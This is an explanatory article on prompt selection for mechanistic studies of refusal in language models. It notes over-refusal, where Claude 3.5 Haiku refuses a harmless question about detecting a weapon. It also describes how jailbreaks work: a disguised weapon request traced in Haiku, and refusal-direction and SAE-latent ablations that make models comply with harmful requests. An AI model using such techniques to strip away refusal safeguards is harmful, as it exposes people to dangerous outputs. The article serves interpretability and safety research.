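# Choosing prompts for mechanistic studies of refusal and jailbreaks in language models

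## What a mechanistic study needs from its prompts

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces new tokens one at a time. Developers of chat models train them further to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, often with a stock phrase that begins "Sorry, I cannot". Even after this training, models sometimes refuse harmless prompts, which researchers call over-refusal. People have also found many jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or framing a harmful request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three types: a string of tokens, found by automatic search, that the attacker appends to the request; a rewrite of the request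 that uses persuasion techniques; and a template into which the attacker inserts the request.

In a mechanistic study of refusal, researchers look at the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply to find which of them produce the refusal, rather than just counting which prompts the model refuses. The model computes nothing until it receives a text, so they need prompts on which to measure or alter its internal activity. These prompts are the study's prompt set, and every result is first a result about them.

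### The tools

Current chat models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The vector's value at a given layer and position is called an activation.

Chat software wraps the user's request in a fixed template before the model processes it. The template tokens between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens, and many refusal studies read activations there. The choice of position matters. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, the refusal rate of Llama-3-Instruct-8B on harmful instructions fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent.

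A difference-in-means direction is a model's average activation on one group of prompts minus its average activation on another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used harmful and harmless prompts to compute what the literature calls a refusal direction, which changes refusal when added to or removed from the model's activations.

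Steering adds a direction r to an activation x with strength α, giving x + αr. Ablation removes the component of x along r, giving x − (x·r)r if r has length 1.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the measured effect depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the component being patched.

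A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call each unit a latent and label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how learned features influence each other and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the graph from a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for some of the original model's components. The replacement may work differently from the original, so they test the graph's predictions by perturbing the features in the original model.

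### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a residual stream had only two coordinates. The first represents harm, and the second represents topic, with household matters at the low end and chemistry at the high end. A researcher has two harmful prompts, at (3,1) and (3,3), and two harmless ones, at (1,2) and (1,0). The harmful mean is (3,2) and the harmless mean is (1,1), so the difference in means is (2,1). A pure harm direction would be (2,0). The extra 1 appears only because the harmful prompts are, on average, closer to chemistry than the harmless ones.

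A researcher cannot detect this from the prompt set alone. The harmful prompts have dot products of 7 and 9 with (2,1), and the harmless ones have 4 and 2, so any threshold between 4 and 7 sorts all four correctly. But a harmless question heavy on chemistry, at (1,5), also scores 7. The same problem affects steering. Adding (2,1) to the harmless prompt at (1,0) moves it to (3,1), which changes both harm and topic. If the model now refuses, the researcher cannot tell which change caused the refusal.

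Topic is a confound here, meaning a property that differs between the two groups along with the property under study. Adding more prompts from the same two sources makes the estimate of (2,1) more precise but doesn't remove the confound. Changing the contrast set, the harmless prompts that the study compares with the harmful ones, does help. With harmless prompts at (1,1) and (1,3), the topics match and the difference is (2,0). A counterfactual pair does this matching for individual prompts, so (3,1) and (1,1) differ only in harm. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with sentiment and topic. Testing whether two properties vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

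Real prompts show the same pattern. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts by the model's activations. On new prompts from the collections used in training, accuracy exceeded 98 percent in every case. On other collections it fell sharply. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on one set of forbidden questions recognised only 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The study then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping their grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. On AdvBench, another benchmark, a classifier for the same Llama model correctly classified 99.5 percent of the original prompts but only 20.6 percent of the innocent versions. When GPT-4o also reworded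 the innocent versions, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent. So the classifier had learned, in large part, how harmful prompts in these collections are phrased.

The prompts alone can cause the collapse. In the two-dimensional case, harm has a coordinate to itself, and the method still returns (2,1). The collapse therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that there is reason to doubt the activations hold a stable notion of harm at all.

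### Population, source and sample

Matching fixes the comparison between two groups, but it doesn't establish how widely the result applies. The target population is all the prompts a study's conclusion is supposed to cover, such as every harmful request users might send to a chat model, in any language and at any length. The source is where the researcher gets prompts, such as a public benchmark. The sample is the prompts the researcher actually runs.

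Mechanistic researchers have been careless about these distinctions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that researchers can seldom specify their population of interest or explain how they sampled from it. He is concerned with populations of models, such as which other models share a circuit found in GPT-2. He mentions prompts only in a footnote, where he rightly notes that they would complicate the problem further.

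Two errors separate the sample from the target population. The first is ordinary sampling error, the difference between the sample and its source, which shrinks as the sample grows. Méloux and colleagues measured it for circuits, the subnetworks of components that researchers think produce a behaviour. In GPT-2 small, an early model, the standard deviation of a connection's exact causal effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they resampled the data and searched for the circuit again, two resulting circuits shared on average 56 percent of their combined connections, across three models and three simple language tasks.

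The second error is the difference between the source population and the target population, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If a benchmark contains only short English commands, even ten thousand of them give no evidence about a long conversation in Portuguese. Held-out prompts are those a researcher sets aside during the search for a mechanism and later uses to test it. They guard against the first error when they come from the same source as the search prompts, but guarding against the second requires prompts from a different source.

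### Three strengths of claim

What a study needs from its prompts depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The most modest claim is that a mechanism occurs on some prompt, and one prompt can support it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced attribution graphs in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and called their cases "existence proofs". The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. Such a sample can still support an existence claim if interventions on the original model confirm the graph, but it doesn't justify generalizing to other prompts. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces, because a graph can show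 how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds any two numbers.

A stronger claim is that the mechanism occurs on most prompts of a stated kind. Supporting it requires many prompts and a careful definition of that kind, because prompts that look like one task to a person may not be one task inside the model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks that differed only in syntax, complexity or domain, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about a box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93 percent of the model's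 behaviour on those questions, but 27 percent on questions about the eighth. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the traces for one task grouped first by sentence template and second by language.

High average faithfulness doesn't show that a set of prompts shares one mechanism. Rai and colleagues also mixed two unrelated tasks half and half, and the single circuit they found was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. None of these tasks is refusal. Refusal may be more uniform, since models answer so many different requests with the same few phrases, but a study should test this with varied prompts rather than assume it.

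The strongest claim is that the mechanism accounts for the behaviour as a whole. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their worked example. If altering an activation changes the refusal rate, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways might also produce refusal, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. The figure is rough because it depends on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

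A claim about the whole behaviour also needs testing on prompts unrelated to it. Across six tasks and five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main components of a layer, were consistent within most tasks but not specific to them. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. Researchers who test only on requests the model should refuse could therefore mistake a circuit that other tasks also rely on for one specific to refusal.

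### Crossing the prompt with the response

Harm is a property of the prompt and refusal is a property of the reply. Crossing them gives four groups.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | harmful-refused | harmful-answered (including successful jailbreaks) |
| **Harmless prompt** | harmless-refused (over-refusal) | harmless-answered |

If a study uses only the harmful-refused and harmless-answered groups, harm and refusal are perfectly confounded. A latent that is active on the first group and inactive on the second might track harm, refusal, or both, and the data can't distinguish these cases. The earlier example had the same problem with topic in place of refusal, but the confounding there was not perfect. Adding the harmful-answered and harmless-refused groups makes it possible to tell harm and refusal apart. A latent that tracks harm should be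 active on the harmful-answered prompts and inactive on the harmless-refused ones, and a latent that tracks refusal should do the opposite. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with whole activations and found both patterns at different token positions, with harm at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the post-instruction tokens.

There are still reasons to use only two groups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) ranks SAE latents using only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, to exclude cases in which the model already behaves anomalously. Keeping only the prompts on which the model behaved as expected, which is called outcome filtering, gives a cleaner contrast, but the contrast alone can't show whether a difference between the groups comes from harmfulness or from refusal.

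The two missing groups can also be hard to fill. Llama-2-Chat-7B refused 100 percent of the AdvBench instructions in the test by Zhao and colleagues, leaving no harmful prompts that the model answered. Researchers then have to use jailbreaks or another benchmark, and the new prompts will differ from the refused ones in wording as well as in outcome. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues search the reply for stock phrases, so a reply that apologises and then complies would count as refused. Joad and colleagues use a trained classifier to judge the replies of steered models.

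### What the researcher chooses

The researcher therefore has to choose the prompts' source, contrast set, length, wording, request categories and number, and these choices interact. Joad and colleagues drew on four benchmarks and sorted the prompts into eleven sets by type of refusal. For three of the benchmarks, they used one shared pool of harmless prompts as the contrast set, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the prompts that call for refusal. If they had used different harmless prompts for each category, those could also have caused the difference. Length and wording also matter, because contrasting curt harmful questions with long, polite harmless instructions yields a direction that partly reflects curtness.

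The number of prompts needed depends on what the study estimates. Joad and colleagues estimated each mean from 32 prompts, while Rai and colleagues used 600 to find each circuit and another 200 to test it. A small set of prompts that behave alike gives a stable mean, but a circuit assembled from thousands of noisy scores needs more prompts.

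## Single hand-picked prompts: Anthropic's traced refusal and jailbreak

Lindsey and colleagues analyzed one prompt at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their case studies include one ordinary refusal and one jailbreak, each with its own attribution graph.

### Why a graph belongs to one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting sparse features for the MLP blocks, using up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement makes errors on any given prompt, so they add corrections, called error nodes, so that its outputs match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws on earlier ones.

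With those fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature with activation 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 2 to the later feature's input, and the total input is the sum of these contributions. The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

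The activations, attention patterns and error nodes all come from one prompt and can change with a different one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but diverges from it further away.

### A refused advertisement

The refused prompt asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will write one for either product alone but refuses the combination, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues present it as a refusal that needs a simple inference, since neither product alone makes the request harmful. They traced the graph back from "I", the first token of the reply, because Claude's refusals usually begin "I apologize".

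In the graph, features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" lead to features for the danger of mixing them. These activate features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features that make "I" more likely. The features for refusing and for the assistant role also inhibit a group of features for warning the user.

The team tested this on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual value. Suppressing the danger features made Haiku write the advertisement and add a warning only later. Suppressing the harmful-request features led to something closer to a public safety announcement, and suppressing the features for the human–assistant format produced an immediate warning. The last result fits the inhibition in the graph, which would have been hard to guess from reading refusals.

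These are good causal checks, with some qualifications. The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Each output is a single completion generated without random sampling, so the tests show that the features affect the output on this prompt, but not how reliably they do so on others.

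### The jailbreak

The jailbreak prompt is a request for instructions for making a weapon, in a form that Haiku does not detect as harmful until it has begun to answer. Haiku gives some information and then refuses to continue. For comparison, the team traced the same request made directly, which Haiku refuses at once. In that case, features for the weapon and features for making things together activate features for making the weapon, which lead to harmful-request and refusal features.

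On the jailbreak prompt, this combination happened late. The graph shows no sign that the model represented the weapon as a whole before it wrote the name. After that, features for the weapon were active, but features for making it were not. The two most plausible refusal-related features the team found at that point reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their maximum on the direct request. The features for making the weapon became strongly active only after Haiku had restated the request in its own words, when they reached roughly 80 percent of their level on the direct request. By then Haiku was in the middle of a sentence, which it usually finished before refusing.

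To test the explanation, Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated one of the "making" features earlier in the reply, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general, at a range of strengths, raised the probability of refusal from negligible to 6 percent but never made it the most likely response. This comparison rules out the simpler explanation that the model only needed a stronger signal about the topic.

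The explanation for why Haiku refuses only once it starts a new sentence is less complete. When the team suppressed the features for sentence boundaries, Haiku refused directly if attention patterns were held fixed but kept complying if they could change. Some of the mechanism therefore lies in how attention patterns form, which the graph leaves out. The explanation still led the team to a prompt change that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

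On the original prompt, Haiku has about a 5 percent chance of refusing just after it restates the request. The team reports that replacing one incidental word made refusal highly probable at the same point. The traced jailbreak is evidently close to the boundary between answering and refusing, which makes it convenient for studying how the two compete but a doubtful guide to jailbreaks that work reliably.

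### A similar prompt, refused for another reason

A month later, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of notes presented as preliminary results. The prompt disguised the same request more simply, and Haiku refused it. The team had examined it during the original study but left it out of the paper. They had meant to use it as a baseline, expecting it to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak.

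The replies were consistent with that expectation, but the graph wasn't. It contained no features specific to making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence on the refusal. This suggested that Haiku would also refuse to explain how to *detect* the weapon. It did, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. Haiku fully answered the same harmless question when it used the disguise from the successful jailbreak. Writing the weapon's name as in the failed jailbreak was enough to make Haiku refuse an otherwise ordinary question about detection.

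So the simpler disguise made refusal more likely, whatever the user was asking. Chen and Lindsey could not find out why, because the harmful-request features in this graph received their input mostly from error nodes. They speculate that the disguise resembles jailbreaks the model learned to refuse in training, but say they have no direct evidence.

The combination of "weapon" and "making" explains refusal on the paper's two prompts but not on a third with the same request, which seriously limits the original explanation. This failure is also the best argument for tracing individual prompts, since a researcher who had read only the replies would have had no reason to suspect a different cause.

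The same follow-up found a problem with the feature labels. The texts the paper displayed to show what activates each feature were too narrow. One feature looked specific to bomb-making requests. It reached 79 percent of its displayed maximum on such a request, but also 78 percent on a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook* and 68 percent on a question about making a chemical weapon. A study of one prompt therefore still depends on the collection of texts used to label its features.

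### Selection for legibility

Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying on a quarter of prompts, but that figure covers every topic they studied, from arithmetic to poetry, so it doesn't show how often the method works on refusals or jailbreaks. The failures are unlikely to be random. The team reports that the method does badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on obscured language, and on replies with no single decisive token. The method also can't easily explain why a model did *not* do something, because the graph shows only active features. Many jailbreaks have several of these properties at once. A long role-play template that produces full compliance is too long to trace, and the main question about it is why no refusal occurred. The jailbreak in the paper was short, and the model's late refusal gave the team a token to trace from.

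Selecting prompts because their graphs are easy to read can badly distort how common a mechanism appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple mechanism produces 30 percent of refusals and gives a readable graph 60 percent of the time, while a more diffuse mechanism produces the other 70 percent and gives a readable graph 10 percent of the time. Then 18 + 7 = 25 percent of all refusals give readable graphs, in line with the reported quarter, but 18 of those 25, or 72 percent, show the simple mechanism. Publishing more readable graphs would make the 72 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true 30 percent.

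An existence claim shows only that a mechanism sometimes occurs, but it is still useful. The team reports that, when the method works, an experienced researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, though validation takes longer. The researcher also doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. The team had expected that a model tricked into starting a harmful answer would tend to continue it, but had not anticipated the role of sentence boundaries. Similarly, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which starts from the refusal direction and looks for the features that feed it, identifies a "sexual content" feature as the strongest influence on whether the model refuses a prompt about hugging. An average over a benchmark could easily hide an influence that appears on so few prompts.

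Single hand-picked prompts can also suggest hypotheses for larger studies. In Anthropic's graphs, the features for harmful requests are separate from the features for refusing, and Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in other models when they compared groups of prompts.

### From one graph to many

Lindsey and colleagues also took a first step beyond single prompts. They generated graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusal, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. These features were also strongly connected in the replacement model's global weights, which estimate how features affect each other across prompts in general.

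The pattern broadly matched the bleach example. Features for particular harms, which were mostly active on ordinary text, activated more general features for harmful requests, and these led to refusal. But the influential features fell into several loose groups, which suggested to the team that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier.

Averaging loses some of the information in the single graphs. A feature with influence 0.5 on a fifth of the prompts and none on the rest has the same average as a feature with influence 0.1 on all of them. An average over features also doesn't record the path by which each one acted, and the team doesn't report how many of the 200 graphs contained the whole chain from the bleach example. Global weights describe connections, but Ameisen and colleagues found them often harder to interpret than individual graphs because of interference between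 weights.

The overlap between prompts can also understate how far a mechanism generalises. Training can split one concept into several narrow features, so two prompts may use the same mechanism through different features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they find as a lower bound. One option is to group similar graphs before averaging them, much as the work on prompt-specific circuits grouped its traces by template and language. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread instead reduces variation in the prompts themselves. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds correct answers, using 129 two-choice questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent. The shared format should make the internal activity easier to compare, but it covers only one kind of exchange.

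*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger search on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 861 harmful prompts, and got less tidy results. For each prompt, the search started from the SAE latents most closely aligned with the refusal direction and looked for a small set whose ablation made the model comply, as judged by a trained classifier. Across all prompts, it returned 2,538 distinct latents for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Ablation succeeded on 33 percent of the prompts for Gemma and 70 percent for Llama. Some of the latents concerned harm or violence, but most had labels that referred to programming constructs and punctuation.

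Many of the selected latents, 1,656 for Gemma and 77 for Llama, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had picked them. Leaving them out of the ablation still reduced successful jailbreaks from about 284 to 103 on Gemma and from about 603 to 372 on Llama. Prakash and colleagues conclude that these latents are backups, which become active when ablation removes earlier ones. An attribution graph of the normal run would omit them because it contains only active features.

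Together with the 200 graphs and the failed jailbreak, this study suggests that the single-prompt account holds only in outline. A path from harm to refusal recurs across many prompts, but the features that trigger it vary between closely related prompts, and the ones active on a given run may have substitutes. The study isn't a replication of Anthropic's, because the models, features and search procedure differ, and starting the search from the refusal direction favours latents that resemble that direction.

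### What a report on one prompt should state

Other researchers can now run such checks using software that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, has used attribution graphs to compare a refused prompt with an answered one. It traced the difference between the tokens "I" and "Certainly", so each feature's score reflects how far it favours one opening over the other. This partly avoids the difficulty of explaining an absent refusal.

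Zenity also published a replacement score of 0.33 for its refusal graph, meaning that only about a third of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through interpretable features without going through error nodes. Every published graph should come with a replacement score, since a simplified diagram looks equally complete whether the score is high or low.

The researchers should also report how many prompts they tried, counted separately for refusals and jailbreaks, and why they abandoned the others. Abandoning a prompt because its graph showed a different mechanism is evidence against the account, but abandoning one because its graph was unreadable is not. They should also explain why they kept this prompt and whether they decided before or after seeing its graph.

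Finally, it should list the paraphrases the researchers tested, including those on which the explanation failed. Some should keep the harmful request and change the wording, as the one-word substitution did, while others should keep the wording and remove the harm. Researchers don't need to trace a graph for every paraphrase, because reading the replies is often enough. With the failed jailbreak, changing "make" to "detect" showed that Haiku's reason for refusing was not what the user had asked it to do.

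## Benchmark prompts against everyday instructions: the refusal-direction study

Arditi and colleagues also began by looking for a circuit. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a post that previewed their paper, reports that activation patching and related methods gave them a rough outline of a refusal circuit but little insight into refusal. They then asked the coarser question of whether one intermediate feature is instrumental in refusal across a wide range of harmful prompts. They couldn't answer that with a single prompt, so they compared averages over two groups of prompts. In 2026, other researchers were still using the method from their June 2024 paper.

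### The prompts

The harmful prompts came from four public collections: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions. MaliciousInstruct contains 100, and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes it as similar to AdvBench. TDC2023 comes from a competition, and HarmBench later absorbed it. The four collections are therefore not fully independent. A random sample from the pooled prompts will contain about five AdvBench prompts for every one from MaliciousInstruct, so AdvBench's peculiarities will affect the sample most.

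The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions that Stanford researchers released in 2023 for training models to follow instructions. Two examples in the post are requests for a list of five books about machine learning and for an explanation of why gamification matters in education.

For each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to extract candidate refusal directions, and 32 of each to select one. They tested the selected direction on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and defences, and on 100 further Alpaca prompts.

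### From many candidates to one direction

The method produces a difference in means at each layer and post-instruction token. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates, and the researchers had to choose one.

The researchers tested each candidate direction on the selection prompts. Ablating a good candidate should make the model stop refusing harmful prompts, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Ablation should also leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, since a damaged model might stop refusing only because it no longer works. Among the candidates that passed the other checks, they chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. In the earlier post, they had used only the effect of ablation to choose a direction.

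Trying 160 candidates on 32 prompts of each kind would require 10,240 full replies. Arditi and colleagues used a cheaper measure that needs only the model's prediction for the first token of the reply. Let P be the total probability that the model gives to typical refusal openings, such as "I". The refusal score is

ln(P / (1 − P)).

The score is 0 when P is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9, and about −2.2 when P is 0.1. It works because models tend to open their refusals in the same way, which is also why Anthropic's team could trace a refusal back from the word "I".

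### What the outcome filter removes

Arditi and colleagues used the same score to filter prompts by outcome. They kept a harmful prompt for extraction or selection only if its score was above zero, meaning the model was likely to refuse, and a harmless prompt only if its score was below zero.

Filtering makes sense because if the model answers some of the harmful prompts, their activations pull the harmful average toward the harmless one, and the difference between the averages becomes a poorer guide to refusal. But the filter also narrows the claim. Suppose a hypothetical model receives 160 harmful prompts, refuses 120 with its usual opening, refuses 16 with different wording, and answers 24. The filter keeps only the first 120, so the direction describes harmful prompts that the model refuses in its standard way. It may or may not describe the other 40.

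Losing the 24 answered harmful prompts is more serious because, without them or any refused harmless prompts, harm and refusal are perfectly confounded. The filter also keeps fewer harmful prompts for a permissive model than for a cautious one, so the 13 directions do not come from exactly the same prompts.

The JailbreakBench test prompts did not go through this filter, but the ablation test also concerns requests that the model would have refused, because ablation can reverse a refusal only where one occurs.

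### What the two interventions showed

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, but added it only at the layer it came from. Ablation made the models answer most of the harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and addition made them refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence that, on these prompts, changing the activations along one direction is enough to cause or prevent refusal. A classifier trained on activations could not have provided that evidence.

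The study does not establish what the direction encodes. The team uses the name "refusal direction" for convenience and acknowledges that the direction may represent harm, danger or something people cannot interpret. One of the steered replies is some evidence that it represents harm. When the team added the direction to the request for machine-learning books, Gemma 7B refused, saying such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. A direction that encoded only refusal would not need to produce that reason, although the model may just have added the excuse that usually follows "I am unable to".

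The refusal-direction study also does not establish that refusals unrelated to harm depend on the same direction. A model may decline because it lacks some information or ability, and benchmarks of harmful requests do not cover those cases. Joad and colleagues later found geometrically distinct directions across eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance.

Successful interventions can't settle the first of these questions, because an impure direction can pass both tests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first coordinate was harm, the second was topic, and the difference in means was (2,1) instead of (2,0). Suppose the model refuses exactly when harm exceeds 2, whatever the topic. Ablating (2,1) moves the harmful prompts from (3,1) and (3,3) to (0.2,−0.4) and (−0.6,1.2), so the model answers both. Adding (2,1) moves the harmless prompts from (1,2) and (1,0) to (3,3) and (3,1),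 so the model refuses both. The direction passes both tests even though topic accounts for a fifth of its squared length.

The post also plots the prompts' activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts in the middle and later layers, which the team takes as strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. This is a poor inference from these prompts, because two groups that differ consistently in any respect can separate in the same way. When Wang and colleagues plotted harmful prompts alongside harmless rewrites of the same form, the two groups clustered together.

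### How AdvBench and Alpaca differ besides harm

Someone comparing the two collections side by side would notice several differences that have nothing to do with whether a request is harmful.

| | AdvBench | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | Crime, weapons, hacking, disinformation | Education, books, everyday knowledge |
| **Phrasing** | Many commands to write a tutorial, guide or set of instructions | Many kinds of task, such as listing, explaining and rewriting |
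| **Length** | Short, with many prompts built on the same pattern | Often short too, but less uniform |
| **Variety** | Many near-copies | Much wider |

Length is probably the least troublesome of these, since typical prompts in both collections are a single sentence. Small formatting details may matter more than expected. The AdvBench prompts quoted in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) have no final full stop, while the two Alpaca prompts quoted in the post do. Arditi and colleagues read activations from the template tokens directly after the request, so a difference in its last character could easily affect those activations.

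If we assume that features add, we can calculate how such a difference affects the direction. Suppose a phrase shifts the activation by a vector v wherever it occurs, and that it occurs in a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones. The difference in means then contains (p − q)v. If 30 percent of the harmful prompts ask for a step-by-step guide and 1 percent of the harmless ones do, the direction contains 0.29v.

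Wang and colleagues provide evidence that such differences are large. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which see only the counts of words and short phrases, to separate harmful collections from harmless ones. Accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent, and most combinations exceeded 95. They also trained classifiers on model activations to separate Alpaca, a harmless set, from BeaverTailsEval, another harmful collection. These reached 94 to 98 percent at the first layer of three chat models, before the models had done much processing. Accuracy exceeded 99 percent on the corresponding base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse, so near-perfect separation does not require refusal training.

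These experiments concern classifiers, which can use any difference between the groups, including differences that do not affect the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, used a selection step that favours candidate directions which change refusal, but this step does not remove the irrelevant parts of the direction it selects.

### How repetitive AdvBench is

AdvBench's prompts are repetitive because of how they were generated. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) explains that the benchmark's creators wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them, chosen at random, to a language model without safety training and asked it for ten more. A model given so few examples tends to repeat their subjects and sentence patterns.

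The best-known repetition in AdvBench is among its bomb requests. According to the LoRA fine-tuning paper, 24 of the 520 instructions mention a bomb and are slight variations of one question. A random draw of 128 AdvBench prompts would contain about six of them. The paper also notes that AdvBench lacks instructions about many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition more systematically. They computed the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench and counted a prompt as duplicated if at least one other was similar enough. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45 percent of the prompts were near-identical to another, and at 0.99, over 11 percent were. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of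 school mathematics problems.

The results depend heavily on the threshold, and requests for different harmful things can score as similar because they are written in the same style. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and evaluating models and so has some interest in the shortcomings of free datasets. But the figure at 0.99 is hard to interpret any other way, and one practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also complained that numerous AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Golchin and Wetter found much less duplication in HarmBench than in AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16 percent of HarmBench was duplicated, compared with 3.5 percent of their mathematics sample.

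When a reader of the post criticised AdvBench, Arditi replied that the criticism seemed to concern a part of the dataset that the team had not used, but agreed that AdvBench is "not the greatest dataset". He wrote that the team used it because it contains many harmful instructions, and that their method might benefit from cleaner data.

This method did not need many prompts, so volume does not justify the choice here as it could for a method that did. The paper used 160 harmful prompts for extraction and selection together, and the post reports good results with fewer prompts than the team's default. The team could have assembled 160 distinct requests and checked them by hand. It is unclear whether that set would have given a noticeably different direction, but a researcher could find out by extracting the direction before and after removing near-duplicates and comparing the two.

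### Why topic alone is an unlikely explanation

The refusal direction appears to be more than an artefact of AdvBench. Adding it to a request for a reading list changed whether the model gave one at all. If the direction encoded only topic, adding it should have changed what the reply was about. Ablating the direction led the model to understand harmful requests and carry them out. This is also hard to explain if the direction encoded only topic, since ablating it might then make the model misunderstand the request.

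The held-out tests also strengthen the evidence. The winning direction was selected from 160 candidates using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so some of its success might have been luck, but that luck would not carry over to 100 new prompts of each kind. The effect also appeared in all 13 models, which came from several developers and varied widely in size, so an accident of one model's training can't explain it.

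Results from 13 models are good evidence that refusal depends on something close to a single direction in many chat models. They are poor evidence that this direction contains only harm or refusal, because all 13 directions came from the same prompt collections. If requests for tutorials contribute to the direction in one model, they may well do so in the other twelve. To test for this, a researcher would have to vary the prompts, for example by using harmless requests matched to the harmful ones in topic and wording.

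### The recipe in 2026

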